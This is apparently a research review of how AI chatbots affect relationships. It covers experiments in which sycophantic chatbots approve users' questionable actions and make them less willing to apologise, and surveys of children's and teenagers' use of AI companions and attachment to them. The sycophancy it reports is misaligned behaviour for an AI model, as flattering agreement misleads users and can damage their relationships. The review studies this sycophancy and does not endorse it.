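Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement changes what people want to do about a conflict. They ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States, whose average age was 38. They had reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, in an October 2025 preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They added a third before *Science* published the paper in March 2026.

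In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as a person in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, including one about living arrangements and household responsibilities. Reddit readers had judged the person at fault in all four, but the participants did not know this. They read a reply that either approved of the person's behavior or agreed with the Reddit readers. Then they rated how right the person had been and how willing they would be, in that person's place, to repair the relationship.

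In the remaining experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past. Cheng and colleagues described four kinds of conflict, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, and kept only people who remembered something very similar, which ruled out more than half of those they recruited. Each participant then exchanged eight messages with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The agreeing version approved of users' actions about as often as the commercial chatbots did.

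Afterward, participants rated three statements from 1 to 7: that they should apologize, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves so it wouldn't happen again. The average measured their willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how people who got agreement differed from people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
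|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them, but half a point on a seven-point scale is still a considerable change after eight messages. For the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Writing a message is closer to actual behavior than giving a rating, although no real person received the messages.

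The agreeing replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why people became less willing to apologize. This explanation would fit the dishes example, in which the chatbot never asks why the parents want help.

A warm, informal reply had the same effect on people's judgments as a machine-like one with the same content. This supports the distinction between sympathy and a verdict, since the approval changed people's minds rather than the friendly tone. People trusted a reply more when they believed it came from a person, but it influenced their judgments just as much when they believed it came from AI. A human friend who always took your side could presumably have the same effect. If chatbots are worse, it is because they agree more often and are always available.

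An important limit of these experiments is that they compared people who were told they had behaved well only with people who were told they had behaved unacceptably. The approval may have made people less willing to apologize, or the criticism may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

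The live experiment also used real conflicts of deliberately ambiguous kinds, and nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have owed no apology, so being less willing to apologize could have been reasonable for them. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that a chatbot's agreement can make someone less willing to apologize when others think they should.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

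Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one and found smaller effects. To make the neutral version, they had to remove the validating language from a model's ordinary replies. They ran the experiments only on American adults, between January and April 2026.

In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem, named someone they would normally ask for advice, and discussed the problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). If that feeling leads someone to skip talking to a friend, the friend has no chance to disagree. However, the researchers asked people what they expected and didn't observe whether the conversation took place.

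A longer experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about situations in which the user had done or was considering something questionable, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. At the end, people with the agreeing chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with others.

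The lower satisfaction was statistically associated with a smaller gap between how well people felt understood by other people and by the chatbot. Participants rated other people as more understanding by 0.56 points in the neutral group, but by only 0.13 in the agreeing group. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that feeling easily understood by a chatbot can raise the standard by which people judge their relationships. The results support this idea, though the effect is small. The researchers argue that small effects could still matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

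Other results from the same research don't support the argument about children, and may count against it. After three weeks, the agreeing chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, which is roughly a readiness to accept that you may be wrong (d = 0.01). Of everything Ibrahim and colleagues measured, intellectual humility is probably the closest to Winthrop's worry about criticism. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the agreeing chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing one with the neutral chatbot did.

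The result on perspective-taking doesn't fit well with Cheng and colleagues' explanation that agreement makes people think less about the other side. It doesn't directly contradict their main finding, because someone can think no worse of a friend and still see no reason to apologize. But it does make it more likely that the disapproving chatbot caused some of the large gap in their experiments. Researchers could find out how much by assigning people to an approving, neutral or disapproving chatbot, measuring willingness to repair the relationship in all three groups, and asking a month later who had apologized.

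Even a perfect version of this experiment would not settle the question about children if the participants were adults. Three weeks of flattery won't erase a 38-year-old's decades of quarrels and reconciliations, but it might have more influence on an eleven-year-old, who has had far fewer. But an eleven-year-old also spends much of the week with classmates, siblings and teachers who disagree freely, while an adult who lives and works alone may seldom hear a contrary opinion.

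### Whether people can discount the flattery

Older children, at least, might learn to protect themselves if people could ignore a chatbot's agreement once they knew it tended to agree. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, most of them between 25 and 44. Each person talked to an agreeable chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label above the conversation, a second saw a label saying the chatbot was AI, a third saw a warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and a fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

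The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and made it seem less objective. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced they were right, and about as willing to apologize, as people who saw no label.

The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. By that standard, they can rule out a useful increase in willingness to repair for the longer warning (d = −0.01, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.09), but not quite for the shorter one, whose range reaches 0.17. Both warnings may also have made people feel slightly less sure they were right, since the ranges for that measure extend to about −0.2. These results suggest that a warning does little, though a small benefit remains possible.

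Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. A warning addresses what people think of the chatbot, but flattery may work by making them feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. People also tend to believe that a bias affects others more than themselves. A teenager could agree that chatbots flatter everyone and still believe that the one she uses is right about her friend.

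### Children aged 11 to 15

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 children in the United States, aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The children read two short conversations instead of talking to a chatbot themselves. In both, a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot was warm and personal, and told the student that it cared and would always be there to listen. The other was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings, and it spoke in general terms about what students experience.

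Of the 253 children who chose one of the chatbots or said that both were equally good, 66.8% preferred the warm one and 13.8% the more reserved one. Including the 31 other children who wanted neither or weren't sure, about 60% preferred the warm one. Parents also tended to prefer it for their children, but by a smaller margin, 53.4% to 28.8%. The children felt emotionally closer to the warm chatbot (3.62 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the reserved one) and trusted it somewhat more, but they did not find it significantly more helpful.

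Children who preferred the warm style had, on average, poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the reserved one. If a warm chatbot also agreed too readily, the children most drawn to it might be those who already had more trouble getting along with people at home. The researchers measured preference and relationships at the same time, so they can't tell whether one affects the other.

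Preferring a warm chatbot is different from preferring a sycophantic one. Both chatbots encouraged the student to tell the group how it felt to be ignored, and in both conversations the student decided to try the next day. The warm chatbot gave plenty of sympathy and said it was proud of the student for thinking about trying again, but it still directed the student back to the group, which Winthrop's imaginary chatbot fails to do. Kim and colleagues wrote the prompts for these conversations, so the conversations illustrate what a chatbot could say to a child rather than what chatbots usually say.

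Their experiment is also far from establishing the Brookings claim, because they didn't ask the children how they would handle a conflict of their own or follow them afterward to see how they did. In a direct test, parents and classmates could report how each child responded to criticism or made up after a fight, without knowing which children had used an agreeable chatbot. Giving children a chatbot designed to flatter them would be hard to justify, but researchers could ethically give some children a less sycophantic version of the one they already use.

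### Practicing with a chatbot

People can also get extra practice at difficult conversations by asking a chatbot to play someone who disagrees. A boy who dreads telling his coach that he is leaving the team could try three ways of saying it, with no risk of hurting anyone. He might then have a conversation he would otherwise have avoided.

Universities have begun to use chatbots for this purpose. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot*, Müller, Lemberg and colleagues (2026) studied medical students who practiced empathetic conversation with a chatbot instead of a person. They hypothesized that one conversation would improve the students' communication in four areas. They present this kind of practice as a way for AI to improve conversations between people, contrary to the general fear that it will make relationships worse. The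 study was a quasi-experiment, a design that usually lacks full random assignment, so it can be harder to rule out other differences between students as the cause of the results. Medical students are also adults who know which skill they are meant to practice.

There is some evidence from children, mostly autistic children and mostly with robots. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* (autism spectrum disorder), a review, cites an average improvement in communication skills of 0.35 from training with robots, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.61. The measure is Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d. The review also cites a finding that children started 26% more remarks to people when their partner in an activity was a robot. This matters because improvement would be less useful if it were limited to speech with the robot or ended with the session.

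These robots are not ordinary chatbots, and the review calls for further validation before clinicians rely on robots that use language models. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism*, another review, describes a closer example, a 2024 study by Lyu and colleagues of a tablet game called EMooly. The game uses GPT models to write a story about a social situation for a particular child. The child reads it with a caregiver, and the two take turns imitating facial expressions. The child then identifies emotions on the screen and answers questions about them.

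Lyu and colleagues tried the game EMooly with 24 autistic children, whose average age was six, and compared it with a traditional slide lesson. The game improved the children's ability to recognize emotions. Each family came for a single visit, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted or helped the children get along with others. Recognizing anger on a face is only a small part of dealing with an angry friend.

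All these programs are what Winthrop calls narrow use. Someone else chose the skill and designed the exercise, and in EMooly a caregiver sat beside the child. They are good evidence that talking to a machine doesn't necessarily make people worse at talking to each other, but weaker evidence about a teenager who is alone with a general chatbot and can stop the exercise whenever it becomes unpleasant.

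The teenager's chatbot may also give in too easily in a practice argument. A girl who wants to negotiate over the dishes could ask it to play her father, who thinks the current arrangement is fair. The practice would help most if the chatbot held out for as long as he would. Anthropic did not study role-playing, but it found that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people pushed back, so the chatbot might well give in sooner than her father would.

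## Attachment to chatbots and time with other people

Attachment to a chatbot could affect a child's relationships even if the chatbot never flattered anyone. In its slides, Brookings quotes a parent who wondered when the family ever sat down to talk properly and feared that a son with personal doubts "might trust an AI platform more than me as a space of confidence."

This fear combines artificial intimacy, in which a chatbot's human-like design makes the boy feel close to it, and displacement, in which he stops bringing his doubts to his parent. Either can happen without the other. He might grow fond of a chatbot and still tell his parent everything, or he might feel nothing for it but take his doubts to it instead of his parent because it answers at two in the morning.

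### How the design invites attachment

Brookings calls this kind of design "banal deception," a term the media scholar Simone Natale introduced for small, everyday illusions in technology that users mostly accept and often help to create. When a chatbot answers a sad message with "I'm so sorry, I'm here for you," the "I" suggests a person and the "sorry" suggests a feeling. Even if the company states on the same screen that the chatbot is AI, the child still gets an impression of companionship. According to Roytburg, the Brookings team pointed to the use of "I" and "me" in chatbots that play a character, and placed these products in a growing "loneliness economy."

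Brookings argues that chatbots' conversational tone and imitated empathy lead many young people to confuse "the algorithmic with the human." People can also become attached to a program without this confusion. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned people's statements into questions, and was disturbed that people confided in it even though they knew it was a program. Reminding a child that a chatbot is only software may therefore do little to prevent attachment.

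Children also love things that can't answer them, such as stuffed animals and television characters. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) think conversational AI is different because it responds to what each child says, remembers earlier conversations, and offers praise and comfort. They describe two children, aged five and six, who named an AI stuffed toy Gremmy, tied a bow around its ear and put it to bed beside their other stuffed animals. Days later, one of the children mentioned something Gremmy had taught her.

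Young children learn a great deal from back-and-forth exchanges with adults. Adults also get tired, misunderstand and need comforting themselves, and Shah and Murphy-Reuter suggest that children learn from dealing with this. Gremmy made a demand of this kind only once, when its battery ran out and it told the five-year-old to find a charger. He began searching the house, and the toy did not suggest that he ask an adult.

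There is some evidence that children experience such programs as company. The children in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt closer to a warm chatbot than to a reserved one. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) cites a survey by Aura of children between 7 and 11, almost half of whom likened their conversations with a digital companion to conversations with "a character or a friend." Aura sells safety tools to parents, and its question combines two different answers. A child would agree whether they thought of a talking toy as a cartoon character or as a best friend.

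### "Digital attachment disorder"

In the same commentary, Brookings states that AI companions exploit emotional vulnerabilities through unconditional regard, "triggering dependencies like digital attachment disorder." Brookings does not define the term, which seems to mean depending on a program in a way that interferes with bonds with people.

Digital attachment disorder is not a diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual or the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Reactive attachment disorder, which has a similar name, is a recognized diagnosis but is unrelated to devices. Clinicians use it for young children who have been severely neglected and rarely seek comfort from the adults looking after them.

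The World Health Organization does recognize gaming disorder. It defines the disorder as losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other interests and continuing despite harm, usually for at least a year and with serious effects on daily life. Criteria like these let two clinicians check whether they would classify the same teenager in the same way, and they let researchers count cases. Digital attachment disorder has no such criteria, so nobody can say how many children have it, or whether a girl who talks to an AI companion every evening does.

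A June 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association, the main professional body of American psychologists, gives Brookings better support. The advisory covers adolescents and AI generally, and Brookings quotes its warning that manipulative design "may displace or interfere with the development of healthy real-world relationships." The warning describes a possibility, as does the Brookings report's own phrase "can impede."

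Prinstein (2025), a psychologist at the association, told a Senate committee that September that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act," because decades of research on adolescents already make the urgent risks clear. This is a reasonable argument for caution, since parents can keep a companion app away from a ten-year-old without waiting for a decade-long study. But the older research is about what friendships do for adolescents, and it can't be used to estimate how many friendships chatbots displace.

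### One in three teenagers

On a slide about changing socialization, Brookings says that one in three American teenagers like talking to an AI friend at least as much as talking to a human. The figure comes from an April and May 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the Common Sense Media report on the survey, gives the exact question: "How do conversations with AI companions compare to conversations with your real-life friends?"

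In reply, 67% of the teenagers rated conversations with AI as less satisfying, including 47% who chose "much less." Another 21% said they were about the same, and 10% found them more satisfying. The "one in three" combines these last two groups, which total 31%, and about two-thirds of those teenagers saw no difference.

The 31% is also hard to interpret because Robb and Mann report the answers as shares of all 1,060 teenagers, including the 28% who had never used a companion and could only have been guessing. If all of these nonusers answered "less satisfying," then 43% of users rated the conversations as good or better. If all the nonusers guessed that the conversations would be as good or better, only about 4% of users gave that answer. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figure can't be used to determine how teenagers who have used companions feel about them.

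It is also unclear who counted as a user. The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but it also allowed for ChatGPT when someone used it as a companion. Education Week reported that the share who had ever used one, 72%, was so high that Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports that 719 of the teenagers came from a panel based on random selection and 341 from a panel that was not, and that the researchers weighted the combined results.

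The same survey has more direct evidence on whether AI companions displace time with friends, but Brookings leaves it off its slide. Among the 758 teenagers who had used companions, 80% spent more time with friends, online or in person, than with AI. Another 13% divided their time about equally, and 6%, or roughly 45 teenagers, spent more time with AI. When asked for up to three reasons for using companions, they most often chose entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Fewer chose constant availability (17%) or freedom from judgment (14%), and fewer than one in ten said that a companion helped them feel less lonely.

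Displacement also includes choosing a companion over a person for particular conversations. A third of users, or about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed, had at some point chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a real person. About half of this group had done so only once or twice, and 4% of all users did so frequently. The figure of nearly a third of American teenagers that Cheng and colleagues cite seems to come from this question, in which case it applies only to users.

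The time a child spends with a chatbot doesn't show how much contact with other people it replaces, since five minutes about a parent's illness might replace an important conversation and an hour of role-play with a cartoon pirate might replace only television. Roytburg repeats a figure of nearly 100 minutes a day for some teenagers who use personalized chatbots. That time could easily have come from videos or games rather than from friends, because American teenagers average eight hours and 39 minutes of screen entertainment a day, as Robb and Mann note.

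### Counting friends as well as users

The other much-quoted survey is reported in *Hand in Hand*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). It questioned 1,030 American students in grades 9 to 12 online between June and August 2025. Of these students, 42% said they "or a friend of theirs" had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year, 42% said the same about mental health support, and 19% about a romantic relationship. A National Public Radio story, carried by the Boston station GBH, set these results beside the Brookings findings but changed "a friend of theirs" to "someone they know," which covers many more people.

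Either wording inflates the rate, possibly by a great deal. Suppose that 1% of students had an AI romance and that each student knew the habits of 20 others. A student would answer no only if all 21 people, including the student, had no such romance. The probability of this is 0.99 multiplied by itself 21 times, or about 0.81. The remaining 19% would answer yes, which happens to match the survey's result:

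1 − 0.99^21 ≈ 0.19

This is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that a student whose friend has an AI romance is no more likely than anyone else to have one.

Students probably know about the private habits of fewer than 20 people, especially if they were thinking only of friends. Reversing the same calculation gives the share of actual users that would produce the survey's results.

| Friends whose habits each student knows | AI romances needed to produce 19% | AI companions needed to produce 42% |
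|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 42% |
| 2 | 7% | 17% |
| 5 | 3% | 9% |
| 20 | 1% | 3% |

Friends tend to have similar habits. If users cluster in the same groups, fewer students outside those groups will know a user, so the table's estimate of the share of users would be too low. Secrecy would also lower the estimate, since a student can't report a romance that a friend has kept hidden, while gossip would raise it.

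The figures were lower in Robb and Mann's survey, which asked teenagers only about themselves. In that survey, 9% used or thought of AI as a friend or best friend, and 8% used it for romantic or flirtatious interactions. These results are much closer to the middle rows of the table than to 42% and 19%, although the two surveys covered slightly different ages and worded their questions differently.

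### Newer surveys

Several larger or more detailed surveys have appeared since the Brookings report. In March 2026 the polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 40% had used it to practice conversations or social skills. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings or problems, or about 9% of the children who used AI, said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did.

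Common Sense Media also asked whom children would go to first with their feelings or personal problems. This question is a better test of whether AI is displacing people than how often children use it, because it makes them choose between the two. A trusted adult was the first choice for 56%, a friend for 32% and an AI chatbot for only 5%. The parent in the Brookings slides had reason to worry about their son, but most children still say they would turn to people.

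The Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with human connection, surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 and sorted them into groups by how they used AI. According to The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'*, 28% rarely or never used it, 39% used it mainly as a practical tool, 18% used it for personal support and 15% used AI characters as companions.

In the largest survey, published in November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 young people around the world. A third said they had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Gault (2026) reported on the survey in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, and Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) quotes the main results.

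Only 7% of the sample had no strong in-person friendship, so even if all of them had an AI companion, another 26% must have had both. At least three-quarters of the young people with AI companions therefore also had a close friend they saw in person. This doesn't rule out displacement, since a friendship can become less close without ending, but it doesn't fit the idea that the typical user has nobody else.

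The table shows how widely the results vary.

| Survey | Who | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Ages 9–17, United States, 2026 | Would take feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first | 5% |
| Robb and Mann | Ages 13–17, United States, 2025 | Use or think of AI as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| The 74 | Ages 13–24, United States, 2026 | Engage with AI characters as companions | 15% |
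| Slashdot | Young people around the world, 2026 | Have an AI companion | 33% |
| Laird and colleagues | Grades 9–12, United States, 2025 | They or a friend have used AI as a friend or companion | 42% |

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the questions. A boy who chats with a pirate character twice a month might say that he has an AI companion but not that it is his friend, and he would still take a serious problem to his sister. Any of these numbers could mislead if quoted without its question.

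News reports in October 2026 also combined different uses. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reported that four out of five teenagers were using chatbots "for schoolwork and emotional support," a figure that doesn't separate the two uses. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) added that most children who use chatbots turn to them when stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework. In a survey from autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that the leading uses among American teenagers were searching for information (57%), schoolwork (54%) and entertainment (47%).

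The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of nine-year-olds, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Age could matter for attachment, because younger teenagers seem more trusting. Robb and Mann found that 27% of those aged 13 and 14 trusted a companion's advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17.

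### Which comes first

Children who use AI more are lonelier on average. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of children who used AI less often or never. Daily users also rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10, slightly lower than the 8.5 reported by children who never used AI.

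These figures could mean that AI makes children lonely or that loneliness leads children to AI, which is why Common Sense Media warns that a single survey can't settle the direction. The first reading is the more natural one, but the same answers can also be grouped by loneliness. Combining the figures with the share of children in each group implies that about 29% of lonely children used AI every day, compared with about 20% of the others, which seems to suggest the second reading.

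Age could also explain some of the difference, since sixteen-year-olds use AI more than nine-year-olds and may also be lonelier. The survey counted summaries in search results and writing assistants as AI, so a daily user might be a child who looks things up every day and has never told a chatbot about their feelings.

Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in emotional uses of AI. Among AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The figure was 48% for children who found it very or pretty hard to make friends and 31% for those who didn't find it hard at all. It seems more plausible that trouble making friends leads a child to talk to a chatbot than the reverse, since most people find making friends easy or hard long before they first use one. But the two could reinforce each other.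 A shy boy who finds relief in a chatbot at thirteen might have less practice at approaching people by fifteen.

The Rithm Project's results complicate this explanation. Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the research, told The 74 that loneliness and how many friends a young person has barely predict dependent use of AI. Better predictors were feeling like a burden to others, being unable to be oneself and having no one to turn to. A 24-year-old participant went back to AI after realizing that "people got tired of me complaining about the same thing over and over again."

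The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because Common Sense Media measured how often children used any AI and the Rithm Project looked at dependence. The Rithm Project also distinguished two groups among young people who say they have many friends and use AI to work through emotions. "Social Processors" treat AI as one source of help among several, while "Private Processors" use it as a substitute because they feel they can't take their problems to the people around them. Only the second group fits the idea of displacement, and counting friends or hours would probably not reveal the difference.

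Rajesh calls feeling like a burden the "driver" of risky use, which a one-time survey can't establish. People who feel like a burden may turn to AI, but it's also possible that someone who stops confiding in friends never finds out they would have been glad to listen, and so comes to feel like a burden. Julia Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study, says that "burdening one another is building reciprocity." A girl who tells a friend about a bad week makes it easier for the friend to turn to her later, and the friend loses that if she tells a chatbot instead.

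### Studies that follow people over time

In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang, Lai, Ke and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents in China, with an average age of about 13, at two points in time to examine whether distress leads to dependence on AI or the reverse. Adolescents with more symptoms of anxiety and depression in the first survey were more likely to depend on AI later, but those who depended on AI in the first survey did not go on to have more symptoms. Wanting to escape problems and wanting social contact helped explain the connection. This supports the view that unhappy children seek out AI. However, the study measured dependence on AI in general, not attachment to AI companions, and would have missed any harm that takes years to develop.

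The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of subject (personal, impersonal or anything the person liked).

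People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. Although the trial was randomized, participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so this result doesn't prove that chatbot use displaced time with other people. Those who were already becoming lonelier may have talked more. Every group also used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

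The randomized comparisons produced smaller and more mixed results. Voice conversations seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with typing, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned to personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, which fits poorly with the theory that intimate conversation creates dependence. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations on topics such as history or household tips were associated with greater dependence.

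Other experiments have found that companions reduce loneliness. Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?*, a commentary on both older and younger users, cites Harvard Business School research in which talking with a digital friend made people less lonely and more connected to others. In that research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily conversations, and feeling heard largely explained it.

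A teenager who feels better after twenty minutes with a chatbot companion each evening may have less reason to phone a friend, and over a year the friendship may weaken even though every conversation helped. Alternatively, the relief may give the teenager enough confidence to phone the friend. A study that measures mood before and after a conversation can't distinguish these possibilities.

The closest thing to a direct test of whether chatbots displace time with other people is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Adults who talked to an agreeing chatbot did not spend less time with others than adults who talked to a neutral one. But both groups used a chatbot, so the experiment tested the effect of agreement and can't show whether chatbot use itself reduces time with others.

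The MIT and Harvard experiments included no children, and research on children's attachment to AI is scarce. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025. Only 5.26% explored how AI affects relationships and attachment, which would be two documents out of 38. Because the lab reviewed policy documents, the figure understates the research in academic journals, but it gives some idea of how little attention organizations concerned with children had paid to the subject.

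Averages also provide little information about rare and severe cases. In 2024 a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and several others brought by families, so no court decided in those cases whether a chatbot had caused a death. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's death, and the company has denied responsibility.

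### Children with fewer people to turn to

Chatbots can displace time with other people only when a child has other people to spend time with. Roytburg relates the Brookings team's example of girls in Afghanistan, where the Taliban bars them from school after the sixth grade. For them, chatbots have become an "educational and emotional lifeline." A fifteen-year-old in Kabul who asks a chatbot about algebra and then tells it about her day no longer has classmates to talk to, and her alternative may be to talk to nobody outside her family.

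The chatbot could still give her bad advice, and she could become dependent on it. It also can't replace school or the friends she would have made there. But without the chatbot she would have very little, while a teenager in Ohio might spend the time with a friend two streets away. Evidence that AI weakens the Ohio teenager's friendships would not show that the teenager who is out of school would be better off without it.

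The example applies only to girls who have a phone and an internet connection, and poorer children elsewhere face the same limit. Dana Suskind, whose book *Human Raised* is about children and AI, told Axios that human connection could become a luxury, with some families able to give their children a low-tech childhood while others "get the artificial replacement." But so far, young people from low-income households in the Rithm Project's survey were three times less likely than others to engage with AI, according to The 74. They were also lonelier, with 21% feeling lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of those from high-income households.

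If loneliness alone led young people to chatbots, the poorer group should have used them more. Access or interest may have mattered more than need. However, Common Sense Media found similar rates of AI use among children aged 9 to 17 at all income levels, so the gap may depend on the ages covered or on what "engage" meant.

A chatbot could lead a lonely child to more contact with people by giving the child a counselor's number or suggesting a talk with an aunt the child has mentioned before. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said that a chatbot had told them where to get support for their mental health. The figure was 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely, so about half of this group did not report receiving even a basic referral.

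## Relations between students, teachers and classmates

Children can lose contact with people by using chatbots for schoolwork, even if they never treat one as a friend. A student stuck on a fractions problem used to have to ask somebody, usually the teacher or a classmate at the next desk, but can now ask a chatbot instead. Chatbots have also made it hard to tell who wrote what, so teachers doubt that students wrote their own essays, and students have the same doubt about their teachers' comments. Brookings treats this loss of trust as a separate risk from harm to social development, but the two overlap, because a student who doesn't trust a teacher is unlikely to accept that teacher's criticism.

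### The instructional core

Brookings judges whether a use of AI helps or harms learning by its effect on the instructional core, which consists of students, educators and content, with parents alongside. A use of AI can increase or limit how much these people take part, raise or lower what they can do, and support or reduce their interaction, which matters most for social development.

*When AI helps learning, and when it gets in the way* (2026), a Brookings tip sheet for parents, illustrates reduced interaction with the example of a child who becomes attached to a chatbot that always agrees and answers instantly. The chatbot feels easier to deal with than classmates, who sometimes disagree or take a while to reply, and over time the child struggles to work in a group. Suppose four students have to plan a poster about volcanoes. If one gets impatient and brings back a finished plan from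 a chatbot, the group no longer has to work one out together.

Winthrop gave the Center for Humane Technology a contrasting example. Students at a public middle school in Hawaii regularly go outdoors to measure the sea level in their communities, then use an AI application to attempt a more advanced analysis than they could manage by hand. This gives them results to discuss with their teacher and one another.

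Many cases are harder to classify, because AI can strengthen one relationship in the core and weaken another. Brookings approves of interactive textbooks that explain a difficult paragraph in a new way, which brings the student closer to the content. But a student who gets the explanation from the textbook doesn't ask the teacher, who then doesn't find out that the paragraph was confusing. Brookings' slides offer no rule for weighing the gain against the loss. Much probably depends on whether the teacher would have had time to answer, which may not be the case in a class of 50.

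### Asking a chatbot instead of a classmate

Some of the closest observations of how chatbots change the way students help each other come from universities. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes each and took place between June and October 2024.

Thirteen of the 17 students said that help from other students now often came through AI. One woman had never used generative AI herself, but when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code from ChatGPT. Another student put her classmates' questions to ChatGPT and passed on the answers. They thanked her for helping so much, but she felt she had done nothing. A third student said that anyone who admits to struggling will probably be told to "just ChatGPT that instead."

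Students already worry that they will look incompetent or be a nuisance if they ask for help, and Hou and colleagues suggest that those whose friends send them to a chatbot may become more reluctant to ask. Asking also takes some social skill. One student explained that you have to read the other person's tone and notice whether they are in a rush, whereas with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite." That is convenient, but a younger student who always chose ChatGPT would get less practice at reading people.

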